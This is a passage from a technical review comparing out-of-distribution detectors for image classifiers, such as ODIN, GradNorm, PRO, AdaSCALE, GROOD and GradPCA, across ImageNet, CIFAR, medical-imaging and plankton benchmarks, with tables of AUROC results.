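Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD set, so it could use a large pixel step on far images and almost none on near ones. In practice, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images a detector will receive, so it needs one setting for all of them.

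OpenOOD v1.5 instead uses one validation set for each benchmark. The ImageNet-1K set contains 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Tuning on this set is more realistic than tuning on the test images, but it favors settings that work on far-OOD images.

Tuning can't explain GradNorm's results, because the standard form of GradNorm has no settings to tune. A detector can also show a large drop from far to near data without using far validation images. Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't use OpenOOD's validation data for their bounding-box score, because changing its settings made little difference. The version with the best near average still falls from 95.1% on the far group to 78.6% on the near one.

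Tuning may well matter for ODIN, but its success on far sets isn't limited to images from the collection used for tuning. It leads MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O, 2.8 on the plants and 6.6 on Textures. If OpenImage-O gave ODIN an unfair advantage, we might expect its lead to be largest on that set rather than on Textures.

Tuning on near-distribution validation images isn't enough to bring ODIN level with MSP on the CIFAR benchmarks. For these benchmarks, OpenOOD tunes detectors on 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that it leaves out of the test. ODIN still trails MSP on the TinyImageNet test images, by 5.3 points of AUROC with a CIFAR-10 classifier and by 0.4 with a CIFAR-100 classifier.

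The range of settings may be the reason. OpenOOD tunes ODIN over two step sizes, and if both hurt detection on near images, tuning can't avoid the harm. With the much smaller step that Galil and colleagues chose, ODIN beat MSP on most networks.

With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is identical to MSP. If the search includes this setting, tuned ODIN can't do worse than MSP on the validation images, so it should do worse on the test images only when they differ from the validation images. Turning off the pixel step while keeping a higher temperature might do even better. TempScale, which has no pixel step, beats both MSP and ODIN on the near group for ImageNet-1K. On the far group, ODIN scores higher, with 89.5% to TempScale's 87.6%.

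Tuning ODIN on near-distribution validation images, with a wider range of settings, could therefore turn its small deficit on ImageNet into a small lead, though it would probably detect far images less well. But the lead would come from the temperature setting, and the method would no longer perturb the image.

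## Do the results hold for other networks and kinds of image?

Most of the results for GradNorm and ODIN so far come from ResNets, and the main ImageNet-1K comparison uses a single ResNet-50. If the two methods trail MSP on near images because of what the images show, they should trail it on other networks too. They do trail it on transformers, but they also lose their lead on far images there. Results for medical images and plankton suggest that ODIN's lead depends largely on whether the unfamiliar images come from a different camera, scanner or laboratory.

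### Two transformers

Yahiaoui and colleagues list OpenOOD results for two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and relates every patch to every other, while Swin-T relates patches mainly within small windows. Each cell gives the near AUROC followed by the far AUROC, in percent.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 73.52 / 86.04 | 76.75 / 86.30 |
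| Maximum logit | 76.46 / 89.57 | 68.30 / 83.54 | 75.66 / 84.80 |
| ODIN | 74.75 / 89.47 | not listed | 68.15 / 73.29 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 39.28 / 41.75 | 47.58 / 35.47 |
| ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 53.21 / 51.56 | 46.47 / 44.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 / 74.25 | 79.04 / 92.60 | 75.18 / 91.49 |

MSP has similar scores on all three networks and does 9 to 13 points worse on the near group with each, so the near sets are hard for transformers too. With the ResNet-50, the maximum logit, ODIN and GradNorm beat MSP on far sets and lose to it on near ones, but with the transformers they trail it on both groups. ViM and KNN still beat MSP only on the far group with Swin-T, but they beat it on both groups with ViT-B/16.

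In contrast, the Mahalanobis detector improves relative to MSP on near-distribution images, from 21 points behind with the ResNet-50 to 5.5 points ahead with ViT-B/16.

On Swin-T, ODIN scores 8.6 points below MSP on the near group and 13.0 below it on the far group, and the pixel step probably causes most of the gap. Without that step, ODIN would rank images much like MSP or the maximum logit, depending on the temperature, and both of these score at least seven points higher than ODIN on each group.

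### Why GradNorm falls below chance

On Swin-T, GradNorm gives a random far image a higher score than a random ImageNet photograph about 65% of the time, which is worse than guessing. At the usual threshold it accepts 97% of far images, slightly more than the 95% that a random score would accept.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC on Swin-T to 64.5%, still well below MSP's 86.3%, but would lower it on the ResNet-50 from 90.3% to 9.7%. A user would need OOD images to find out which sign to use.

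The way transformers scale their features may explain this. In a ResNet-50, the features that enter the last layer are averages of non-negative activations, and an image that strongly excites many of them has a large feature norm. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T instead apply layer normalization after their last block, which shifts and rescales the features to have a mean of 0 and a fixed spread. This removes most of the differences in norm between images.

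After that, the sum of absolute values mostly reflects how evenly the activity is distributed. The lists (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) have the same mean and spread, but their absolute values add up to 4 and 2.83. If familiar images activate a few features strongly and unfamiliar ones activate many features weakly, the unfamiliar images get the larger feature norm, and GradNorm's first factor wrongly scores them as more familiar.

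This is a conjecture, and it fits ViT-B/16 better than Swin-T, which averages its features over the image after normalizing them. The results for ASH give it some support, because ASH also depends on the size of individual activations, and its score falls from the best in the table to roughly chance on both transformers.

### One network, 56 training recipes

Transformers usually differ from older ResNets in training as well as in design, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the design fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each, including ODIN and GradNorm. Their eight OOD sets were the five from OpenOOD v1.5, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

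The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives each network's average AUROC over all detectors and test sets. The table shows these averages, in percent, for six of the 56 networks.

| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 78.62 | 79.65 |
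| TorchVision 2, which combines Mixup, CutMix and other techniques | 80.92 | 74.33 |
| Strong adversarial training, on images altered to fool the network | 54.55 | 70.62 |

More accurate networks tend to detect OOD images better, but only up to the accuracy of the original recipe. Above that accuracy, the relation is slightly negative. TorchVision 2, the most accurate network in the study, has one of the lowest detection scores.

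Only two of the other 55 recipes, AugMix and AutoAugment, have a higher average than the original recipe, both by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that data augmentation helps OOD detection. The later study supports this for a few kinds of augmentation and contradicts it for Mixup and CutMix, at least when results are averaged over this many detectors.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the features. Training with Mixup, CutMix or TorchVision 2 compresses the features, pushes more activations toward zero and narrows the range of the top logit, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that depend on particular activation patterns decline most. GradNorm has its best or nearly best result on the original recipe, which Krumpl and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-specialization to plain training. OpenOOD's standard ResNet-50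 is also plainly trained, so a poorly suited network is unlikely to explain GradNorm's deficit on that benchmark's near-distribution images.

The type of OOD image accounts for the largest share of the variation in AUROC, 34%. The combination of recipe and detector accounts for 21%, the recipe alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near sets, the combination's share rose to about a third. They explain that nearly all detectors struggle on near images, which hides some of the differences between them.

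MSP's sensitivity to classification errors also extends beyond one network. Across the 56 networks and all types of OOD image, MSP separates correctly classified photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but its AUROC for misclassified photographs is only 67.7%. KNN's AUROC drops less, from 89.1% to 84.0%.

### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* contains three medical benchmarks, each with its own convolutional classifier. Besides near and far out-of-distribution sets, each benchmark has images of the known classes that look different, for example because they came from another scanner.

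| Benchmark | Classifier's task | Known classes, changed appearance | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | classify cells in microscope images of one kind of tumor | same kind of tumor, imaged differently | other kinds of tumor | cells with another stain or from needle samples |
| PhaKIR | name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery | frames with smoke | other instruments in similar operations | bowel polyps and eye surgery |
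| OASIS-3 | separate healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans | another scanner or another type of MRI scan | brains with strokes or tumors, and CT scans | MRI scans of hearts and abdomens |

The tables in *OpenMIBOOD* do not include GradNorm. These are the AUROCs for MSP and ODIN, in percent:

| Benchmark | MSP, near | ODIN, near | MSP, far | ODIN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
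| MIDOG | 55.90 | 61.37 | 80.91 | 85.08 |
| PhaKIR | 50.16 | 41.78 | 32.51 | 71.82 |
| OASIS-3 | 53.50 | 59.53 | 78.45 | 58.63 |

On ImageNet, ODIN does worse than MSP on near images and better on far ones. Only PhaKIR shows the same pattern. On MIDOG, ODIN does better on both groups, and on OASIS-3 it does better on the near group but much worse on the far one. Neither method is much use on the near images, where most scores are close to chance.

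ODIN's tuned settings on MIDOG and PhaKIR were T = 1 and ε = 0.0014. At T = 1, ODIN differs from MSP only in the pixel step, so the differences between them in the table measure that step's effect. The step adds 4 to 5 points on both MIDOG groups. On PhaKIR, it lowers the score by 8 points on the near group and raises it by 39 on the far group.

Five of the seven sets in MIDOG's near group differ from the training images in hardware or staining as well as in tumor type. The other two come from the same institute as the training images and use the same hardware and staining protocol.

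| Near sets in MIDOG | MSP | ODIN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets with different hardware or staining | 55.5 | 63.4 | +7.9 |
| Two sets with the same hardware and staining | 56.9 | 56.2 | −0.7 |

ODIN's advantage disappears when only the kind of tumor changes. A Mahalanobis detector that uses every layer of the network shows the same contrast more sharply, scoring at least 98.9% on each of the five sets but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two. It also separates differently imaged pictures of the known tumor from the ID images with an AUROC of 99.2%, so it evidently reacts to the imaging.

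Similarly, ODIN's near-distribution lead on OASIS-3 comes entirely from the CT scans, which use a different technology from MRI. ODIN scores 92.6% on them and MSP scores 47.9%. On the MRI scans of strokes and tumors, ODIN averages 43.0% and MSP 56.3%.

These results support a version of the style explanation in which an image's technical source matters more than a recognizable style such as a sketch. However, they are rough, because the three ID test sets contain only 251, 427 and 181 images or scans, and the PhaKIR test frames all come from one operation. If that operation looks different from those in the training videos, its frames may get low scores, which could explain why MSP falls so far below 50% on the far group.

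*OpenMIBOOD* also reran the ImageNet-1K benchmark. Tuning gave T = 10 and ε = 0.0014, and ODIN reached the same averages as in OpenOOD. With 1,000 classes, T = 10 already makes the softmax nearly flat. For example, if the top logit is 15 and the other 999 are 0, the top probability is only 0.004. Without its pixel step, ODIN should then rank images much as the maximum logit does. This strengthens the earlier inference that the step hurts ODIN on ImageNet's near sets.

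### Plankton from one camera system

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, built a benchmark that separates new subjects from new sources more cleanly. They started from a collection of images from Daya Bay in China and divided its 92 categories by content:

- 54 categories of common plankton serve as ID.
- 26 categories of related but rarer or less important plankton form the near group.
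- 12 categories of bubbles, particles, body fragments and similar clutter form one far group.

A second far group consists of seven unrelated datasets, including CIFAR-10, house numbers and textures. These differ from the plankton images in both subject and source, whereas the bubble images differ in subject but come from the same collection as the plankton. AUROCs are in percent.

| Detector | Related plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
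|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| ODIN | 94.19 | 92.72 | 96.78 |
| GradNorm | 81.05 | 79.57 | 92.79 |

Within the Daya Bay images, all three methods do slightly worse on bubbles and particles, which are further in meaning from the training classes, than on related plankton. ODIN stays within a point of MSP on both groups, and GradNorm trails MSP by 13 to 14 points. On images from other sources, ODIN leads MSP by 9 points and GradNorm leads it by 5. Similarity of meaning doesn't easily explain why results on these images differ from those on bubbles and particles, since neither group shows plankton.

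Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network three times each, but weakened the comparison by reporting each detector on the kind that gave it the best test result. MSP's figures come from DenseNets, ODIN's from a ResNet-18 and an SE-ResNeXt-50, and GradNorm's from a Vision Transformer. The team tried ODIN on only three of the nine kinds because it needs so much computation.

Some detectors share a network, which allows a fairer comparison. On the SE-ResNeXt-50, TempScale, which has no pixel step, scores 92.19% on bubbles and particles and 89.77% on the unrelated datasets. ODIN scores half a point higher on the first group and seven points higher on the second, so the choice of network doesn't explain its advantage on images from other sources.

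GradNorm's advantage may not hold for other networks and kinds of image. On the same Vision Transformer, the maximum logit scores 94.19% on the unrelated datasets, compared with 92.79% for GradNorm, and it beats GradNorm by eight points on images of bubbles and particles.

GradNorm works best with a Vision Transformer here, which is surprising given its scores of about 40% on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet. Han and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch with ordinary cross-entropy and gave every network 2,048 features before the last layer, whereas a standard ViT-B/16 has 768. The extra features may no longer have the fixed spread that layer normalization imposes. Whatever the cause, these results show that GradNorm doesn't fail on all transformers.

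## Can redesigned gradient and perturbation scores do better?

ODIN raises the classifier's confidence on every image, familiar or not, and GradNorm gives every feature the same weight. These design choices may hurt their performance on near-distribution images. If so, other ways of using perturbations and gradients should do better. Several newer methods do beat comparable scores on these images, but often only part of the gain comes from the perturbation or gradient itself.

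Two of these methods perturb the image. PRO, introduced by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, perturbs it to lower the classifier's confidence instead of raising it. *AdaSCALE* uses a perturbation to set how strongly it scales an image's activations. Two others use gradients. ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, take the gradient with respect to an artificial OOD example. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, compare the direction of an image's gradient with the directions typical of the training classes.

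The table shows how many points of AUROC each method gains on ImageNet-1K over the closest score without its perturbation or gradient.

| Method | Compared with | Near gain | Far gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, applied to MSP | MSP | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| AdaSCALE | SCALE | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| GROOD | KNN | +7.8 | +4.6 |
| GradPCA | PCA on features | – | +2.9 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. AdaSCALE's near average includes ImageNet-O, and GradPCA's main ImageNet tests have no near group. GradPCA's figure is also for a ResNetV2-50, while the others are for a ResNet-50.

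### PRO: lowering confidence

PRO can be added to any score that uses the softmax probabilities. With MSP, it works as follows:

1. Record the image's MSP.
2. Backpropagate the score to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Record the new score, and repeat the step up to K times.
4. Use the lowest recorded score.

The minimum is necessary because a step that should lower the score sometimes raises it. Chen and colleagues saw this often for OOD images when the step was large.

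For small steps, PRO subtracts the quantity that ODIN adds:

log S(after one PRO step) ≈ log S(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x)‖₁

PRO therefore works only if confidence changes more steeply for OOD images than for ID ones, the opposite of ODIN's condition. If both methods use the same score, images and small step, we expect at most one of them to improve the ranking.

Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN fails on near images because it raises their false confidence, while the confidence of ID images is already high and can hardly rise further. The formula for the slope at T = 1 supports this:

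∇ₓ log p_max = Σₖ pₖ · ∇ₓ(z_max − zₖ)

The term for the top class is zero, so the weights of the remaining terms add up to 1 − MSP. This sum is 0.01 for an image with 99% confidence and 0.40 for one with 60%. If the logit gaps are equally steep, log S changes 40 times as fast for the less confident image.

This effect alone can't improve detection, because MSP already ranks the less confident image lower. To do that, PRO has to lower OOD scores more than the scores of ID images that start with the same confidence. We can infer that this happens from an improvement in AUROC, but not from the larger average drop that Chen and colleagues observed for OOD images.

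These are PRO's gains in AUROC points over two unperturbed scores, MSP and GEN, on OpenOOD's standard networks:

| Benchmark | MSP, near | MSP, far | GEN, near | GEN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, PRO helps more on near images than on far ones, the reverse of ODIN's usual pattern. It cuts MSP's FPR95 on near images, the share wrongly accepted, from 48.2% to 35.2%. With GEN, PRO reaches a near AUROC of 90.7%, about the same as KNN's 90.6%, without storing training features.

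Tuning on near images is unlikely to fully explain PRO's gain, since ODIN still scores below MSP with such tuning. PRO also improves results on CIFAR-100, which wasn't used for tuning. However, PRO's tuning covers more settings than ODIN's, with step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.01 and up to seven repetitions.

The temperature doesn't explain the difference either. On CIFAR-10, one version of PRO uses T = 1,000, a temperature at which the high-confidence effect disappears. It reaches 90.1% on the near group, compared with 87.5% for the maximum logit, which ranks images in nearly the same order as this version would without its perturbation. In these networks, near images therefore seem to have steeper slopes than in-distribution images, which would make ODIN's step harmful and PRO's helpful.

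On ImageNet-1K the benefit is small. Chen and colleagues paired each of four base scores with each of four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three with data augmentation. None of the 16 near-OOD AUROCs rose by a full point, and five fell. Chen and colleagues explain that the same perturbation lowers the confidence of ID images more when a classifier has more classes, so ID and OOD scores fall together. As with ODIN, tuning on far-OOD images may also limit the near-OOD results.

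On ImageNet, PRO raises TempScale's far AUROC from 87.6% to 89.6% but lowers its near AUROC from 77.1% to 76.5%. The perturbation does not explain the far gain. The example settings for this version are T = 10 and a single step of 0.00001, which hardly changes the image. The results almost match the maximum logit's 89.6% and 76.5%, as we would expect from the higher temperature alone.

Training the network to withstand altered images makes PRO more useful on CIFAR-10. With this training, PRO raises GEN's near AUROC from 90.1% to 93.2%, while ODIN scores 77.1%, though these results come from a single trained network. On ImageNet, two networks trained for robustness, NoisyMix and SIN-IN, made softmax scores worse, particularly on near images.

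### AdaSCALE: how far the activations move

AdaSCALE extends SCALE, which multiplies an image's activations by a factor before computing the energy score. The factor depends on the ratio

r = sum of all activations / sum of the activations above a chosen percentile

Suppose the activations are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. If only the largest is above the percentile, r is 16/8 = 2. If the two largest are above it, r is 16/12 = 1.33. SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r), which is 7.4 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, so a higher percentile produces a higher score.

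SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. AdaSCALE lowers it for images that seem unfamiliar:

1. Backpropagate the top logit to the pixels, and select the 5% of pixel values with the smallest slopes.
2. Change those values by 0.5, and run the network again.
3. Add up how far the top 1% of the original activations moved. Call this sum Q.
4. Combine Q with a correction term C, the sum of the perturbed values of the top 5% of activations, as Q′ = 10Q + C.
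5. Find the share F of ID reference images that have a Q′ no higher than this image's.
6. Set the percentile to p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), and compute the scaled energy score.

For the ResNet-50, p_min is 80 and p_max is 85. AdaSCALE's perturbation changes far fewer pixel values than ODIN's, but each by much more. AdaSCALE also measures the effect on the activations, which shift more for OOD images, rather than on the confidence.

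*AdaSCALE* includes tests that show how much each part contributes. All the AUROCs below are for the same ResNet-50, in percent.

| Version | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE, fixed percentile | 74.20 | 95.39 |
| Percentile set by the top activations of the unaltered image | 76.23 | 95.67 |
| Percentile set by Q alone | 78.14 | 95.73 |
| Full AdaSCALE | 78.98 | 96.14 |
| Q used directly as the score | 72.32 | 68.13 |

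Adapting the percentile without perturbing the image gains two points on the near group. The full method gains another 2.8, so more than half of the improvement depends on the perturbation. Q is a weak score by itself, but it is unusual in doing better on near images than on far ones, so it can add to an energy score that already handles far images well.

The gradient contributes almost nothing. When the method picks the 5% of pixel values at random, near AUROC falls only from 78.98% to 78.67%. Random selection also cuts the running time from 2.9 to 1.6 times SCALE's. Choosing the most influential values instead lowers near AUROC to 75.78%, and changing every pixel value lowers it to 73.08%, below SCALE. A small random disturbance therefore works better here than changing the whole image in the direction of the gradient, which is closer to what ODIN does.

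Stored training features hardly matter either, since ten ID reference images are enough for a near AUROC of 78.5%. Tuning matters more. Lowering p_min from 80 to 75 raises the near AUROC to 81.7% but lowers the far AUROC by half a point, so the chosen value of 80 favors far images. Across eight networks, fixing p_min at 60 and tuning only p_max lowers the average near AUROC from 80.5% to 79.7%. SCALE averages 70.4%, so the choice of p_min explains little of the lead over SCALE.

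AdaSCALE's near-distribution gain over SCALE on the ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because one of the three near sets, ImageNet-O, was chosen to fool a ResNet-50. Yahiaoui and colleagues list an average of 81.36% for SCALE on the other two sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Its average over all three is 74.20%, which implies a score of about 60% on ImageNet-O. The same calculation for MSP gives 28.6%, almost exactly the 28.7% that Lafon and colleagues measured, so it seems reliable. If AdaSCALE scored 74% on ImageNet-O, the improvement on that set alone would account for its entire near-distribution gain.

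Other results suggest that the gain isn't limited to ImageNet-O. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the top activations moved 1.78 times as far for SSB-hard images as for ID images, the highest ratio among seven OOD sets. The ratio was 1.29 for NINCO and 1.14 for the iNaturalist plants. On RegNet-Y-16, which has a different design, AdaSCALE raises near AUROC from SCALE's 82.9% to 89.2%.

AdaSCALE's largest gains over SCALE occur where SCALE performs poorly. On ViT-B/16, AdaSCALE raises the near AUROC by 17 points, from 56.2% to 73.1%, but MSP already reaches 68.6%, so the gain over MSP is 4.5 points. On Swin-B, another transformer, AdaSCALE gains 13 points over SCALE and 4.7 over MSP. On CIFAR-10, where SCALE works well, AdaSCALE gains 1.1 points on the near group and 0.7 on the far group.

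Two papers from 2026 present methods that do about as well as AdaSCALE or worse on ImageNet. *Catalyst* (2026), another scaling method, reports an FPR95 of 16.5%, against 16.9% for AdaSCALE. *DAVIS* (2026), which uses the dominant activations and their variance, has an FPR95 4.5 points higher than AdaSCALE's on a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, however, a version of DAVIS has an FPR95 of 15.6%, against 39.1% for AdaSCALE. AdaSCALE accepts about 59% of near-distribution images on the ResNet-50, so the figures around 17% in the *Catalyst* comparison probably come from far-distribution sets and don't show which method is better on near ones.

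### GROOD: a gradient toward an artificial outlier

GROOD works with prototypes, which are average feature vectors. It computes one for each class from the training images and adds one for OOD images. The score takes five steps:

1. Create OOD-like features from the training images. Take an image's features after the network's first block, and average them with the first-block prototype of the class that the classifier ranks second. Then pass the mixture through the rest of the network.
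2. Average the resulting feature vectors to get the OOD prototype, q.
3. For a test image with features h, treat the negative distances to the class prototypes and to q as logits. The softmax then gives a probability p_ood that the image belongs with the OOD prototype.
4. Take the gradient, with respect to q, of the loss for assigning the image to a known class.
5. Compare this gradient with the gradients of all the training images. The distance to the nearest one is the score, and a larger distance means a less familiar image.

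The mixtures contain features of two classes, so they tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundaries. GROOD therefore needs no real OOD images. As with GradNorm, the gradient has a closed form and doesn't require backpropagation:

gradient = p_ood · (h − q) / ‖h − q‖

Its length is p_ood, and its direction points from the OOD prototype to the image's features.

In an invented example with two features, using gradients makes an unfamiliar image stand out more from a familiar one. The prototypes of the two classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the OOD prototype is at (1, 1), and every training image lies exactly on its class prototype. A familiar image at (3.5, 0.2) has a p_ood of 0.11, and an unfamiliar one at (2, 2) has 0.67. In the original feature space, the unfamiliar image is about 5 times as far from the nearest training image as the familiar one is (2.83 against 0.54). In gradient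 space, it is more than 9 times as far (0.66 against 0.07).

GROOD is therefore a nearest-neighbor method on transformed features, so KNN is the natural gradient-free method to compare it with. Each cell gives the near AUROC, then the far AUROC, as ElAraby and colleagues list them.

| Benchmark | MSP | KNN | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 90.64 / 92.96 | 91.16 / 93.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 78.90 / 84.44 |
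| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 83.40 / 92.19 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 / 85.23 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 78.91 / 94.80 |

Unlike ODIN and GradNorm, GROOD beats MSP on both the near and far groups of ImageNet-1K. On the near groups of the other benchmarks, it beats MSP by three points on CIFAR-10, ties with it on ImageNet-200 and loses to it on CIFAR-100. GROOD also avoids GradNorm's collapse on transformers, with a near AUROC of 76.5% on ViT-B/16 and 76.1% on Swin-T, though MSP scores slightly higher on Swin-T, at 76.75%.

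ElAraby and colleagues tested the separate parts on CIFAR-10. The size of the gradient alone gave a near-OOD AUROC of 89.4%, and adding the nearest-neighbor search raised it to 91.2%. Using gradients toward the class prototypes instead of the OOD prototype gave 89.9%. Plain KNN on stored training features already reaches 90.6% on this benchmark, so the gradient transformation adds only 0.6 points.

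The larger gain on ImageNet-1K could come from the OOD prototype, the use of class averages or the gradient formula. The tests on CIFAR-10 can't show which matters most on ImageNet. Comparing different OOD prototypes on ImageNet-1K does show that the choice has a large effect:

| Source of the OOD prototype | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mixtures, the standard version | 78.91 | 94.80 |
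| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 83.50 | 94.60 |
| OpenOOD's validation images | 78.05 | 96.16 |
| Random noise | 75.23 | 94.55 |
| Average of the class prototypes | 71.25 | 82.21 |

Changing this one reference point moves the near AUROC by up to 12 points. When the reference point is the average of the class prototypes, GROOD is no better than KNN on near images and much worse on far ones. The gradient formula is the same in every row, so it can't account for GROOD's lead by itself. Choosing the prototype that gives 83.50% because of this table would be tuning on the test images.

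Real OOD examples help much more if they come from the test set itself. When ElAraby and colleagues built a separate prototype for each OOD set from 100 of its images and tested on the rest, the near AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose to 91.0%, compared with 79% for a single prototype built from validation images of several OOD sets. The features contain much more information about near images than GROOD can use without examples from the test set, as Li and colleagues also found with their oracle.

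### GradPCA: the direction of the gradient

GradNorm measures how large a gradient is. GradPCA tests whether the gradient points in a direction typical of the training data, regardless of its size. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

For each class, GradPCA averages the gradients of the training images with respect to the weights of the last hidden layer. It applies PCA to these class averages and keeps the directions that explain 99% of their variation. If g is a test image's gradient, ḡ is the average over all classes and P projects a vector onto the kept directions, the score is

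s = ‖P(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

The score is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within the familiar directions and 0 if none of it does. Seleznova and colleagues expect ID images to score high because, in a well-trained network, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. An OOD image of a fur seal could still score high if it activates the network in the same way as a sea lion, because its gradient would then point in a familiar direction.

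The main ImageNet tests don't show whether redesigned scores do better on near-distribution data, because their OOD sets are scenes from Places and SUN, plants from iNaturalist, and textures. The table gives average AUROCs over these sets, in percent, for two networks. Only the ResNetV2-101 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Detector | ResNetV2-50 | ResNetV2-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.51 | 61.74 |
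| KNN | 61.31 | 72.97 |
| DICE | 91.72 | 70.58 |
| PCA on features | 87.36 | 74.89 |
| Kernel PCA on features | 78.65 | 78.77 |
| GradPCA | 90.22 | 82.10 |

GradPCA beats PCA on features by 2.9 points on one network and 7.2 on the other. Both methods learn familiar directions from training data, so gradients seem to add something. But the methods also differ in other ways, and running GradPCA's exact steps on class-average features would be a cleaner comparison. The gradient of a layer's weights also contains the layer's input activations, so it isn't independent of the features.

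GradPCA's advantage is less clear by FPR95. On the pretrained network, it accepts 66.2% of OOD images, compared with 64.4% for PCA on features and 56.1% for kernel PCA. Tuning is unlikely to explain GradPCA's AUROC lead, since Seleznova and colleagues used the basic version without tuning it for each network.

Seleznova and colleagues also find that the best kind of detector depends on how the network was trained. Methods that learn what familiar data look like tend to do better with pretrained features, while methods that look for unusual outputs, such as ODIN, do better on networks trained from scratch. KNN and MSP follow this pattern in the table, but PCA on features scores 12 points lower on the pretrained network.

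A gradient method can do well on far-distribution data and still do poorly on near-distribution data. In the ImageNet-1K comparison by ElAraby and colleagues, GAIA, a 2023 detector based on abnormal gradients with respect to a network's features, reaches 90.2% on the far group. On the near group it reaches 67.0%, 9 points below MSP and 6 below GradNorm.
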